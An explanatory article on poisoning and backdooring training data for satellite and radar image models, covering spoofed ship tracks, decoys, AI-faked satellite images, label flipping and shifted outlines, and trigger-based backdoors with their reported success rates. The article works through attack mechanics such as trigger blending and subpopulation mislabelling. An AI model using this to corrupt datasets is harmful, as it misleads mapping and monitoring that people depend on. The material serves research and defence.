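A small ship is only a few bright pixels in a typical radar image, and a person often can't tell what kind of ship it is. AIS broadcasts can help identify it with little effort. Paolo, Lin and colleagues (2022) used them in *xView3-SAR* to help label 243,018 ships and offshore structures in 991 radar images. They wanted to train models to find "dark" vessels, which do not broadcast their positions and are often involved in illegal fishing.

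In xView3, a detection program marked bright spots in each image. A second program looked for an AIS track that fitted each spot and, if it found one, gave the spot that ship's identity. The team then added an estimate of the ship's type and whether it was fishing. Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022) explain in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* that the nearest AIS message may be minutes or hours earlier or later than the image, so the matching program uses past ship movements to estimate where the ship could have been when the image was taken.

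Because the process starts with bright spots, a phantom ship on empty water, which has no radar echo, gets no label and does no harm. A false position can do harm when it lies near a real object. If a fishing boat has switched off its AIS and a phantom cargo ship is reported nearby, the program may give the boat the cargo ship's identity. The training set then has a "non-fishing" label on the kind of vessel it was meant to help find. A real ship that broadcasts a shifted position can cause two errors, because its own echo loses its label and its identity may go to another vessel.

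Mismatches between AIS and radar are too common to serve as a warning. In the 24 images that Kroodsma and colleagues studied, 102 of 493 radar detections had no AIS match. Radar also missed about a quarter of the ships broadcasting AIS, and nearly all of the missed ships were under 60 metres long. A false position for a small boat therefore looks like an ordinary missed detection. Large ships are easier to check. One of the naval vessels in Global Fishing Watch's investigation was 100 metres long but did not appear in a radar image that clearly showed two trawlers about a third of its length.

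The automatic process produced all the labels in xView3's 554 training images, about 64,000 going by the paper's percentages. Trained annotators examined only the 437 test images, where fewer than 2% of the labels rely on the automatic process alone. The test therefore measures fairly reliably whether a model can find ships.

The dataset is less reliable for testing whether a model can recognise fishing vessels. Annotators often could not distinguish them from other vessels in the images, so the labels came from AIS and from a model that infers a ship's activity from its movements. Paolo and colleagues cite 99% accuracy for that model, but this figure doesn't show how well the model would handle tracks designed to look like fishing. If such tracks had affected the labels in both the training and test data, the test scores would not reveal the problem.

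The xView3 paper describes nine steps for building the dataset, and none is a check for false AIS broadcasts. Global Fishing Watch, which supplied the AIS data, may remove some during its own processing. There is no evidence that spoofing corrupted xView3. The dataset is also large enough that an attacker would need about 640 wrong labels to corrupt 1% of the training set. FUSAR-Ship, another radar dataset with automatic AIS labels, has only 1,851 ships, so 19 wrong labels would corrupt the same share.

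The images in xView3 come from European and West African waters. A similar dataset built from the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 would be much riskier. With most ships not broadcasting their positions, the images would contain many unlabelled radar echoes that could be matched to a false position.

### Staged scenes

Decoys and camouflage can corrupt training data without anyone altering an image. If an army puts a dummy aircraft on a runway, the satellite records it accurately, and a signature on the image would correctly confirm that the image is genuine. The error occurs when an annotator labels the dummy "aircraft". Camouflage causes the opposite error. The annotator marks a tile containing a hidden launcher as empty, and the model trains on it as an example of bare ground. This error may be more useful to the adversary, because a model trained on many such tiles may ignore the same camouflage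 elsewhere.

A decoy's quality matters less in coarse images. According to Soar Atlas' *Spotting Fake Satellite Imagery* (2026), a guide from a public map platform, the best commercial images usually show about 30 centimetres per pixel and free ones about 10 metres. A 19-metre fighter jet would be about 63 pixels long in the commercial images and two in the free ones. A crude dummy could pass for a jet at two pixels, though few annotators would try to label aircraft at that resolution. Painted shapes should fool only optical sensors, because paint barely changes a radar echo.

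A dummy that stays in place for two years appears in every clear image of the site, so someone who collects tiles from many dates may include it dozens of times, in the test set as well as the training set.

Most decoys are probably meant to mislead an opponent's analysts or draw fire, and to affect training data only as a by-product. A dataset containing images of them is still tainted. If the deception is discovered, the dataset's builder can correct the labels, and the model may then learn to recognise that type of decoy. But an adversary who knows this could make real vehicles resemble the exposed decoys.

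There is little evidence that decoys have corrupted training data. In the Chinese exercise that Defense One described, decoy guns fooled a system that was already trained. A widely shared picture from March 2026 supposedly showed fighter jets that Iran had painted on an airbase to attract American strikes, but these decoys existed only in the picture. Islam found in *Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base* that someone had made it with Google's AI tools, and Fact Crescendo found in *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral “Satellite” Images* that the supposed official confirmation was also false.

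### Synthetic satellite images

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues, led from the University of Washington, showed that a model could produce realistic but false satellite images of real places. GIJN's *Deepfake Geography* explains their term for this, "location spoofing", and gives two earlier fakes as examples: a fire in New York's Central Park and lights across India on Diwali night.

The team used a generative adversarial network, in which one model makes images and a second classifies them as real or fake, and the first gradually improves in response. The system learned the visual character of one city and applied it to the base map of another, according to *Evaluation of Pre-Trained CNN Models for Geographic Fake Image Detection* (2022). The resulting image has the second city's street plan and the first city's look. Such fakes are particularly troublesome for someone building a training set,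 because the roads line up with a real map and an automatic labelling process would find no error in their positions.

Making such images took specialist work in 2021. Newer generators are widely available, and researchers have produced fakes in bulk. *Deepfake Geography* (2025), a paper on training detectors to recognise them, combined two research collections into a set of about 134,000 real and generated satellite images. The fakes in these collections are labelled as fakes, so they would become a hazard only if somebody copied them into another dataset without the labels.

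On 30 July 2026, Google added an image generator to Google Earth that let users zoom in on a place and type a description of what should appear there. Matt Korda objected in the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) that a fake missile base would take no longer to make than a fake housing plan. He demonstrated this by adding a fake Russian missile silo next to a real one. Other researchers quickly made images of bomb craters and burning buildings.

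Google replied that every image carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that its own tools can detect, and that it blocked harmful subjects. Korda answered that researchers had already disproved the watermark claim, that the examples showed how weak the blocks were, and that ordinary people would rarely check. The Straits Times' *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026) reports similar complaints from other experts. Google withdrew the feature on 31 July. Schenck's *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged people were sharing screenshots that seemed to break its rules, and planned to bring the feature back with stricter safeguards.

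The withdrawal removed a convenient tool, but people had been making such images without it for months. DW's *Fact check* (2026), published in March, notes that AI tools had already made it trivial to add damage to a real picture from Google Earth or Bing Maps.

### Fakes from the Iran war

The best-known example came from the Tehran Times, a newspaper aligned with the Iranian state. It posted "before" and "after" pictures of an American radar in Qatar that a drone had supposedly destroyed, and the post received more than 950,000 views. Chopra (2026), in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, reports that researchers found the "after" picture was an AI-altered Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain. Google's detector found a Google watermark in the image, according to AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*. The fake was harder to dismiss because it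 was partly right about the event, as genuine satellite images showed real damage at the Bahrain base.

Another account on X posed as MizarVision, a Chinese company that analyses satellite images and does not use X. DW found that the account had posted a picture of a real refinery in Qatar with copied plumes of smoke.

Commercial operators had restricted images of the region to prevent their use in targeting, so there were fewer genuine pictures to check the fakes against. The shortage also led people to doubt real evidence. Soar Atlas says many people thought Iranian press images of a crater at an airbase in the United Arab Emirates were fake, but when it compared them with Airbus images of the site, it found the same damage. A dataset builder who removes every disputed picture would lose some genuine ones, probably from the places where labelled examples of war damage are scarcest.

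### From fooled people to tainted datasets

These cases show that fakes circulate widely, but they are weaker evidence that people believe them, because people can view an image without believing it. Experiments with other kinds of images suggest that many people would believe them. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed about 287,000 judgements by players of an online game, who told real pictures from generated ones 62% of the time. Guessing would give about 50% if the two kinds were equally common. In a study described in Kellogg Insight's *To Spot AI Fakes, a Little Training Goes a Long Way* (2026), American intelligence analysts scored 73% before a short training session. Neither study tested satellite images, which most people know less well than faces or street scenes.

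No fake satellite image is publicly known to have entered a GeoAI training set as a real one and changed the resulting model. The closest case is an upload to Soar Atlas. A user submitted a real image from the satellite company Vantor that an AI tool had sharpened and coloured. The tool had exaggerated a fire on a ship and removed some of the haze, and a MizarVision watermark had replaced the original. The upload shows that altered images reach platforms where people look for map data, but Soar Atlas does not report that anyone trained a model on this one.

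Soar Atlas advises readers to check whether a picture lines up with real coordinates, since invented scenes often do not. That test is much weaker against fakes built on genuine images. In the Tehran Times case, the underlying picture was a genuine image of a base, so most of it would have lined up.

The risk depends mainly on where a builder gets the images. Someone who downloads them from a space agency's archive is unlikely to collect a picture from social media. A web collection like RS5M is more exposed, because a good fake would pass its filters. RS5M is too old to contain the 2026 fakes, but a new collection made the same way could.

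Fact-checks could also add to the problem, because they reproduce the fakes they expose. DW published one such fake with the caption "This is not a real satellite image of the Persian Gulf". A program that collects captioned images could store that pair as a training example, and if a later step shortened captions to place names, the fake would be labelled "Persian Gulf".

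## Wrong labels and shifted coordinates

A genuine image can mislead a model if its label is wrong. An attacker who can edit labels doesn't need fake images, a hidden trigger or access to the images that the finished model will process. The simplest method is label flipping, which the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) defines as selectively altering training labels while leaving the data unchanged.

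An attacker can corrupt map data in more ways than swapping one class for another. Deleting a building's outline labels its roof as bare ground. Moving a boundary can shrink the labeled area of a lake or a military site. Shifting a whole layer of correctly drawn outlines puts each one beside its object. False ship broadcasts can corrupt ship labels in a similar way. All these errors also happen by accident, so studies of ordinary "label noise" show much of what a poisoner could achieve, although few of them were about deliberate attacks.

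### Scattered errors

Suppose a model sorts tiles into ten types of land cover, and 40% of the forest tiles have wrong labels, spread evenly over the other nine types. "Forest" is still the label on 60% of these tiles, and each wrong label is on only about 4%, so "forest" remains by far the best answer for a tile that looks like forest. If all the wrong labels are "pasture", the split is 60 to 40, and "pasture" becomes the better answer once it is on more than half of the forest tiles.

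In *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing*, Kröber, Hoxha and Roscher (2026) use this ratio between the correct label and the most common wrong one to explain why concentrated errors are harder to detect and remove. They mislabelled some of the training images in two standard collections, UC Merced and EuroSAT, and kept the test labels correct. With 10% of the training labels wrong, accuracy fell by 1.4 to 5.5 percentage points. The loss was smallest when errors were spread evenly over all classes in UC Merced, and largest when they were concentrated in a few pairs of classes in EuroSAT.

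However, with 70% of the labels wrong, accuracy fell by at least 45.7 points, even where the errors were evenly spread and the correct label was still the most common. This is probably because large networks can memorise individual wrong labels, especially when they have few examples. The EuroSAT training set in this experiment had only about 2,160 images, and Kröber and colleagues note that a larger dataset might have reduced the drop.

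Models that map buildings show similar tolerance. Nogueira, Diaconu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Benchmark for Label Noise Estimation and Ranking in Remote Sensing*, took 5,000 tiles from Louisiana and Germany and corrupted the building labels in every one. Depending on the tile, they shifted, rotated, resized or distorted the outlines, deleted 30% to 60% of the buildings, or added up to five false ones. A common mapping network trained on these labels reached an F1 score of 78.3 out of 100, compared with 84.9 for the same network trained on correct labels. The F1 score penalises both missed and falsely reported building pixels.

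A loss of less than seven points is small for a training set in which every label was altered, but it outweighed the benefit of more data. A network trained on only 1,250 tiles with correct outlines scored 82.1. Nogueira and colleagues caution that their artificial errors do not fully capture systematic or spatially linked mistakes, the kinds an attacker would most likely choose.

An average can also hide a severe loss of accuracy in one class. Maiti, Oude Elberink and Vosselman (2022), in *Effect of Label Noise in Semantic Segmentation of High Resolution Aerial Images*, gave a random wrong label to 10% of the pixels in their training data. On test images of Potsdam, Germany, overall accuracy fell from 88.0% to 85.0%, but accuracy on cars fell from 89.7% to 38.0%. They attribute this to the small size of cars, which gives the model little context.

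Rarity may also contribute. If cars cover 2% of the pixels and the model has six classes, randomly mislabeling a tenth of all pixels puts a false "car" label on about as many pixels as actually show cars. An attacker could therefore make a model worse at finding vehicles without targeting them, although changing that many labels would be conspicuous.

### Labels that miss their images

Maiti and colleagues also shifted the labels by one metre in random directions. This made 7.75% of the training pixels wrong, fewer than in the test with 10% random errors, but overall accuracy in Potsdam fell further, to 83.1%. Accuracy for buildings fell only from 96.7% to 94.5%. A one-metre shift affects only the edge of a large roof, but it can leave much of a car mislabelled.

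Shifting labels in a consistent direction is worse than shifting them at random. In *Align and Segment*, Guthula, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared the two using satellite images of Las Vegas with 30-centimetre pixels. In one version of the data, they moved every building label 50 pixels (15 metres) in the same direction. In the other, they applied random shifts of up to 50 pixels along each axis and small random rotations. They measured overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means two maps match exactly.

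The randomly moved labels had an overlap of 0.53 with the true buildings, but a model trained on them reached 0.71. The consistently shifted labels had an overlap of 0.46, and the model trained on them reached only 0.39. When the shifts are random, no single displacement fits all the examples, so the model does best by marking the roof itself. When every outline is shifted 15 metres in the same direction, the model can fit the labels almost perfectly by marking the ground at that offset from each roof.

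Flipping and rotating the training images together with their labels raised the second model's overlap from 0.39 to 0.72. A label to the right of its building is to the left in the mirrored copy, so the consistent error becomes more random. Many developers already flip and rotate images to get more training examples, which gives them some protection against a uniform shift. This does not help against deleted labels, because a building with no label in the original has none in the mirrored copy either.

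Accidental misalignment is so common in building outlines that a reviewer would have little reason to suspect an attack if someone moved the outlines in one district by a few metres. According to Guthula and colleagues, OpenStreetMap outlines can be several pixels off, and those in the same neighbourhood tend to be off in the same direction. They trace such errors to mistakes in fitting images to the terrain and in land-registry records. In a separate dataset covering 41 cities, the OpenStreetMap outlines had an overlap of only 0.54 with hand-corrected roof outlines, partly because the satellite photographed some buildings at an angle.

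### Errors confined to one group

An attacker can also mislabel only one recognisable group of examples. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small everyday photographs. Adding 126 poisoned examples made a model misclassify 74% of the pictures in one group, while its accuracy on other pictures stayed about the same.

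Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, give a theoretical reason why so few examples can be enough. They consider a model that labels each group using only that group's training examples. To make the fewest errors in training, it must give the whole group its most common label. An attacker who flips more than half of the group's labels therefore controls the label the model gives the whole group, however small the group's share of the dataset.

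Real models also learn from similar examples outside the group, which makes the attack harder. Gupta and colleagues ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on personal records, internet comments and photographs of celebrities, and found that larger models were generally more vulnerable. They left two false labels for every correct one in one group of 314 comments. The smallest model's accuracy on that group fell by 2 percentage points, while a larger model's fell by 82.

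Poisoning mostly failed against the very smallest groups. Accuracy on them fell by an average of only 4 points in the comments and 9 in the photographs. Photographs were also harder to poison than personal records. For groups making up about 3% of the training data, the largest model lost up to about 80 points on the records but only about 25 on the photographs. The researchers suspect this is because the records list each person's group, whereas a model has to infer it from a photograph. They did not test satellite images.

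### One port in 100,000 tiles

In a hypothetical dataset of 100,000 tiles, 200 show one port. A model labels each tile as developed or undeveloped land and is right 95% of the time, both at the port and elsewhere. An attacker then changes the port's labels to "undeveloped", and the retrained model gets every port tile wrong. Because the port makes up 0.2% of the tiles, overall accuracy falls only from 95% to 94.81%.

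Chance could easily produce a difference that small. If the team tests the model on 10,000 randomly chosen tiles, the standard error of a 95% score is about 0.22 percentage points, which is larger than the effect of the attack.

Even this small drop appears only if the test labels are correct. If the test tiles come from the same tainted dataset, the poisoned model's errors count as correct, and a clean model loses accuracy for labeling the same tiles correctly.

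| Test | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| All tiles, correct labels | 95% | 94.81% |
| Port only, correct labels | 95% | 0% |
| All tiles, tainted labels | 94.82% | 95.01% |
| Port only, tainted labels | 5% | 100% |

The poisoned model gets a slightly higher overall score than the clean one when both are scored against the tainted labels, so a team choosing between them by score would pick the poisoned model. To see the damage clearly, the team needs to test the port separately and use independent labels. With independent labels but no separate test, the overall score is 94.81%, which looks normal. If the port is tested separately against the tainted labels, the score is 100%.

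In the Las Vegas experiment, the model trained on consistently shifted labels had an overlap of 0.39 with the true buildings but 0.79 with the shifted labels. These results came after an automatic alignment step that had failed to remove the shift. A team that had only the shifted labels to test against would have thought the model was about twice as good as it was.

Testing by region works only if the regions are small enough. If the port lies in a province with 2,000 tiles, the province's accuracy falls to 85.5%, which should prompt questions. If the smallest unit tested is a country with 20,000 tiles, accuracy falls only to 94.05%.

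Very small regions cause false alarms instead. Suppose a team divides its test data into 1,000 regions of 20 tiles each. Even if the model is 95% accurate everywhere, about 75 regions will have three or more errors by chance, and about 16 will have four or more. A port where all 20 answers are wrong would still stand out. But an attacker who reduced accuracy there to 80% would cause only four errors, and the port would look like the regions that had four errors by chance. Teams can reduce this problem by deciding in advance which places matter most and collecting more test tiles there.

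Labels are not independent if they come from the same original map. A second supplier offers no protection if it copied its outlines from the same OpenStreetMap edit. A team can check a small sample instead of relabeling everything. An annotator who looked at 20 images of the port would see quays and warehouses, and could establish within an hour that the model was wrong about all 20.

The example assumes that the attack succeeds completely, which may be difficult. The port is a very small group, of the kind that mostly resisted poisoning in Gupta and colleagues' experiments. The dataset probably also contains other ports with correct labels, so the model may learn what quays look like there and recognise them here too. The attack is more likely to work if the port looks unusual, or if the model receives each tile's coordinates along with the image, as some geospatial models do. Coordinates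 directly identify the port's tiles, so the model could learn a false rule for that location alone.

### A comparison from traffic noise

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) reports a case in which a rare class did collapse. Dahme trained a small neural network to sort vehicles into six types, using about 9,600 sound recordings of single vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne. Dahme then relabelled 48 trucks as cars, which was 0.5% of the dataset but about 26% of the trucks in the training data. Averaged over three runs, the poisoned model classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, while the clean model classified almost none of them as cars. Overall accuracy was 87.6% before and after the attack.

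This effect was stronger than the theory of isolated groups predicts, since nearly three quarters of the training trucks still had the right label. Cars outnumbered trucks by about 30 to one, so the model may already have favoured "car" when a recording was unclear, and the 48 false labels may have strengthened that bias enough to produce the effect.

Some of the numbers are hard to reconcile. Dahme estimates that misclassifying nearly all the trucks should lower overall accuracy by about 2.9 points, but the reported accuracy didn't change. This could be because the clean model was already mistaking most trucks for something other than cars. Cars made up 84.4% of the recordings, so a model that labelled every recording "car" would have scored only about three points below the clean model. The paper also reports relabelling 192 trucks at its highest poisoning rate, although it says the training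 data contained only about 182.

The exact success rate may therefore not hold up, and there are other reasons not to expect the same rate for imagery. Dahme tested one compact network and acknowledges that the small number of trucks partly explains the result. The 48 wrong labels may have less influence on a pretrained foundation model. A port also probably differs more from an empty shore in a photograph than a truck differs from a car in a recording. Dahme argues that thermal cameras, radar and laser scanners have the same weakness, but tested none of them.

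With any sensor, overall accuracy can hide the loss of a rare class, just as it hides the loss of the port. Dahme recommends checking the score for each class, which should reveal this attack if the test labels are correct. It might not reveal the attack on the port, because the port is only a small part of the large "developed land" class.

### Distortion required by law

Governments also require changes to maps and images for reasons unrelated to machine learning. China requires approved map services to use GCJ-02, a coordinate system that shifts each position by an amount that varies from place to place, officially to protect national security. An ordinary GPS position plotted on one of these maps without conversion appears 100 to 700 metres from where it should be.

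A model builder can run into this problem by laying building outlines from a Chinese commercial map over satellite images that use ordinary coordinates. The effect depends on the image resolution. With 10-metre pixels, an offset of 300 metres is 30 pixels, and a model might learn it as a consistent shift. With 30-centimetre pixels, the same offset is 1,000 pixels, which is wider than many training tiles. The labels would then describe a different neighbourhood, and the model would learn very little from them.

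Free software can convert between the two systems to within a metre or two, so a builder who knows which system a map uses can easily repair the damage. Someone who receives finished tiles without that information may not realise that anything is wrong. Converting everything automatically is also risky. OpenStreetMap's data for China use ordinary coordinates, and some companies shift their satellite images to match the official maps, so converting only the labels would create the misalignment it was meant to remove.

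Omissions are harder to repair than offsets because no conversion formula can restore a missing feature. Chinese rules bar public maps from showing sites such as military bases, dams, power facilities and prisons. If a model builder uses such a map to label satellite images, a tile that clearly shows a base may be labeled as empty. The mapmaker is obeying the law, but the effect on training is the same as if an attacker had deleted the base from the labels.

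Some image providers blur or pixelate sensitive sites, often at a government's request. If annotators treat the blurred patches as empty land, the model may learn to ignore them. If they use another source to label the patches "military base", the model may learn to detect blurring instead of runways and bunkers. It would then score well on other images from the same provider but miss bases in unblurred images.

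## Hidden triggers in satellite and aerial imagery

In the relabelled port example, the model got the port wrong every time, so anyone checking it against reliable labels would have found the error. A backdoor is harder to find because the model maps the port correctly unless the image contains the trigger. Since 2022, researchers have planted backdoors in several kinds of models that analyse satellite and aerial images. In the experiments described below, they did this by editing image files, and the one team that imitated a marking on a real roof had little success.

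### How a model learns a trigger

Suppose a model classifies image tiles by what they show, and an attacker wants it to map certain harbours as forest. The attacker adds a small white square to a corner of some of the harbour tiles in the training set and changes the labels of those tiles to "forest", leaving the other harbour tiles unchanged.

During training, the model predicts a label for each tile, and the training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the label in the dataset more likely next time. On the clean tiles, quays and boats appear with the label "harbour", so the model learns to associate them. The poisoned tiles show the same quays and boats but are labelled "forest", so the program treats "harbour" as an error. Only the white square distinguishes these tiles from the clean ones, so the easiest way for the model to reduce its errors is to associate the square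 with "forest". No clean tile contains the square, so this association does not interfere with the first.

When a harbour tile contains the square, the two associations compete. If the model gives every label a score and picks the highest, an ordinary harbour tile might score 6 for "harbour" and 1 for "forest". If the square adds 8 points to "forest", the same tile with the square scores 6 for "harbour" and 9 for "forest", so the model labels it "forest". Ordinary test tiles don't contain the square, so benign accuracy barely changes.

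This works only if using the trigger helps the model fit the training labels. In the example it does, because the poisoned tiles have false labels that the model can't match from the harbour alone. If the labels were correct, the model could match them without using the square.

### The white square

Brewer, Lin and Runfola carried out the first experiment of this kind on satellite images in 2022. According to the review *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022), they trained VGG-16, a standard image network, on UC Merced, a small collection of aerial scenes sorted by land use, and on a set of images for judging road quality. They put a 25-by-25-pixel white square in the corner of some training images and changed those images' labels to one they had chosen. *Sub-Band Backdoor Attack in Remote Sensing Imagery* (Islam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting success rate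 as high.

UC Merced images are 256 pixels wide, so the square covers just under 1% of the picture. Each pixel shows about 30 centimetres of ground, so a real object of that size would be 7.5 metres across. Anyone who opened one of the poisoned files would probably notice the square.

### A trigger spread over the whole image

Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, looked for a trigger that a reviewer would be more likely to miss. They used the wavelet transform, which splits an image into a small, blurred copy and several layers containing the edges and textures that the blurring removed. The blurred copy holds the low frequencies, which are the broad changes in brightness and colour.

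The attacker applies the transform to a training image and to a second picture, which serves as the trigger, and mixes the two blurred copies value by value:

x' = (1 − α)x + αt

Here x is a value from the training image's blurred copy, t is the matching value from the trigger, and α is the trigger's share of the mix. If x is 100, t is 150 and α is 0.4, the result is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 150 = 120. The attacker then adds the training image's edges and textures back to the mixed copy, so roofs and roads stay sharp and mainly the overall tone changes.

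Dräger and colleagues tried two trigger pictures. One was the average of ten images from different classes, and the other was stitched together from strips of ten images. They set α at 0.4 and poisoned 30% of the training data, which for UC Merced meant 315 of 1,050 images. They moved each poisoned image's label to the next of the dataset's 21 classes, for example from "airplane" to "baseball diamond", rather than using a single target label.

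When trained on data containing the stitched trigger, the common network ResNet18 had an accuracy of 93.81% on clean images, compared with 95.71% for a clean model. The difference is 20 images in a test set of 1,050. On images with the trigger, the attack succeeded 88.76% of the time.

The stitched picture was easier to notice than the averaged one because it left horizontal patterns like a watermark. The averaged picture had a success rate of 73.33%. When Dräger and colleagues blended the stitched picture directly into the images, the success rate was 91.24%, slightly higher than with the wavelet transform. However, the transform avoids the blurred look of plain blending.

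They also tested the white square under the same conditions. It succeeded against ResNet18 on only 45.05% of UC Merced images, but on 93.56% of images in AID, a larger collection from Google Earth. The number of poisoned examples may explain much of the difference. Each poisoned image's label was moved up by one class, so the model had to learn a different wrong label for every class. It had an average of 15 poisoned images per class in UC Merced and 50 in AID. Brewer and colleagues had used a single target label, which should be easier to learn.

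### What these success rates count

In this study, an attack succeeds if a triggered image gets any wrong label. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition for targeted attacks, which requires the model to give the label the attacker chose. With 21 classes, a model that labelled triggered images at random would be wrong about 95% of the time, so a success rate of 88.76% shows that the trigger disrupts the model, but not that an attacker can control which label it gives. An attacker would need that control to have aircraft hangars mapped as barns, though not to make a map useless.

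Some of the errors would also have happened without a backdoor. The clean ResNet18 was wrong on 4.29% of ordinary images. Dräger and colleagues do not report its error rate on blended images, which might be higher because blending changes the images' tone. In one of their weaker variants, they blended in only the broadest patterns of the averaged picture. The success rate was 19.43%, but the trigger had added little, since the same poisoned model also got 14.76% of ordinary images wrong.

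They were also the first to test backdoors in semantic segmentation of such images, in which a model labels every pixel. They used aerial images of Vaihingen, a German town, at 9 centimetres per pixel. A poisoned PSPNet network reached an average F1 score of 82.32 on ordinary images, compared with 83.06 for a clean one. On images blended with the averaged picture, it mislabelled 85.34% of pixels. The white square had almost no effect, with 15.50% of pixels mislabelled, probably because a mark in one corner has little influence on distant pixels.

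Random labels would again look like a successful attack, since they would be wrong on about 83% of pixels with Vaihingen's six classes. But there are signs that the models had learned the specific errors in their false labels. In satellite images of Zurich, a poisoned model mapped water as railway when the trigger was present, which matches the false labels it was trained on, since "railway" comes directly after "water" in that dataset's list of classes. A table of which wrong label each class received would have shown how common this was.

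### Patches that could lie on a roof

A blended trigger exists only in the image file, so the attacker has to edit each image before the model processes it. In *Eroding Trust In Aerial Imagery*, Lanier, Dhakal and colleagues (2023) asked whether an attacker without that access could use an object on the ground instead. They simulated this by adding patches to satellite images of Shanghai from SpaceNet, a public collection for mapping buildings.

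In one study, researchers trained a model to decide whether an image contained a building, and imagined an attacker who wanted to hide buildings. They put patches only on training images without buildings and left the labels correct, so that the model might learn to associate the patch with "no building". They then put patches on roofs in the test images, using a separate program to find the buildings' outlines so that each patch would lie entirely on one roof and cover no more than a set share of it. They made some patches by adjusting the pixels step by step to mislead a similar model, and others with a generative adversarial network.

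The clean model was about 93% accurate. The researchers poisoned 1%, 10%, 15% or 30% of the training data and compared accuracy on patched images with that baseline. The most damaging combination of patch type and poisoning rate, generated patches at 1%, cut accuracy by 11% relative to the baseline, from about 93% to 83%. In the other seven combinations, accuracy stayed between 96% and 101% of the baseline. The researchers called the attack very weak.

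Even the one partial success is doubtful. If the patch had caused it, more patches should have worked at least as well, but at a rate of 10% the same kind of patch cut accuracy by only 1%. The paper reports no repeated runs to show how much such results vary by chance. It also gives two different test set sizes, 927 and 1,389 images.

| | Dräger and colleagues | Lanier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
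| Trigger | One picture blended into the whole image | Patch on part of the image, with some variation |
| Labels of poisoned images | Changed to the next class | Left correct |
| Task | 21 types of scene (UC Merced) | Building or no building |
| Poisoning rate | 30% | 1% to 30% |
| What they measured | Triggered images with any wrong label | Accuracy on patched images, relative to baseline |
| Result | 88.76% wrong (ResNet18) | 89% to 101% of baseline |

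Lanier and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the failure. One is that backdoors may work only in extremely accurate models, whereas theirs was merely good. Results on the UC Merced dataset show that high accuracy is not essential, at least when the attacker can change labels. AlexNet, an older network, classified only 90.19% of ordinary images correctly when trained on clean data, yet Dräger and colleagues' stitched trigger succeeded against it 92.19% of the time.

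Another explanation is that the patch varied too much from one image to the next. In the experiments, even small variations seemed to stop the model from learning the association. This would be a serious obstacle outside the laboratory, because the appearance of a real marking changes with the season and time of day.

Their remaining explanation is that the patch appeared only where there were no buildings, so the model could ignore it and learn to detect buildings instead. This seems the most convincing of the three, because an image of an empty field labelled "no building" is easy to classify without the patch, so training does little to make the model use it. Dräger and colleagues used false labels, so their models could not rely on the real content of the image instead of the trigger.

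The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. Testing the Shanghai patches with false labels, or the blended trigger with correct labels, would have separated the effect of the labels from that of the trigger.

### Poison with correct labels

Lanier and colleagues' attack is a simple form of clean-label poisoning. More elaborate forms try to make the model rely on the trigger even though the labels are correct. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) describes two of them.

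In the first method, the attacker slightly alters an image to make its real content harder for a model to recognise, and then adds the trigger. A barn tile treated this way still looks like a barn to a person and keeps its correct label, but the model learns to rely on the trigger more than on the barn. In the second method, known as the hidden trigger attack, the poisoned images contain no visible trigger. The attacker adjusts the pixels of a barn tile until a model's internal representation of it resembles that of an aircraft with the trigger. Learning to label this tile "barn" also makes the victim's model more likely to label an aircraft with the trigger "barn".

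Both methods had done well in their inventors' tests. Schwarzschild and colleagues re-created those tests with 100 trials each and got success rates of 86% for the first method and 69% for the second. They then tested both under common rules, training networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and allowing the attacker to alter 500 images, or 1% of the training set. The success rates fell to 1.00% and 2.67%.

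The original tests had favoured the attacks in several ways. Some used networks that few people would choose in practice, and the hidden trigger attack's success rate was as low as 18% against the more common ResNet-18. Some allowed larger changes to the images, which could leave "clean" pictures visibly distorted. Success also depended on the size of the patch and which two classes the researchers picked.

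Schwarzschild and colleagues found that randomly flipping and cropping the training images made every attack they examined much less effective. An aerial image has no natural top or bottom, so GeoAI developers can flip and rotate it freely. Lanier and colleagues did both, but the training settings that Dräger and colleagues list for their scene experiments include neither.

Schwarzschild and colleagues examined only attacks in which the labels stay correct, so their findings don't show that all poisoning is fragile and are little help in judging the white square or the wavelet method. They also tested attacks that use no trigger and aim to make the model misclassify one particular picture. One of these worked 85% of the time on CIFAR-10 when the attacker had a copy of the pretrained network the victim was building on, but only 8.5% of the time when the victim used a different one.

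In GeoAI, an attacker would often have a copy of the pretrained network, because many contractors build on openly released foundation models. But the attack targets one exact picture, and satellite pictures of the same place differ each time. A similar attack's success rate fell from 92% to 7% when researchers flipped the target picture. Neither of the two backdoor methods exceeded 10% in the same tests, even when the attacker knew the pretrained network.

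### Captions and everyday photographs

Newer clean-label attacks are stronger. In *CBV*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) attacked vision-language models, which describe pictures or answer questions about them. They aimed to make a model report a dog wherever a triggered picture showed a person. They used an image generator to redraw the most important part of an ordinary photograph so that it carried hidden features of a triggered one, and left the caption unchanged.

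The researchers poisoned 5% of the training data and counted an attack as successful if the word "dog" appeared in the answer. On four models, the success rate for captions was between 84% and 88%. Older clean-label methods stayed below 15% in the same tests. Against one of the models, poisoning 2% of the data was enough for a 60% success rate. The attacker needed only a dataset that the victim would download, without knowing the victim's model or taking part in its training.

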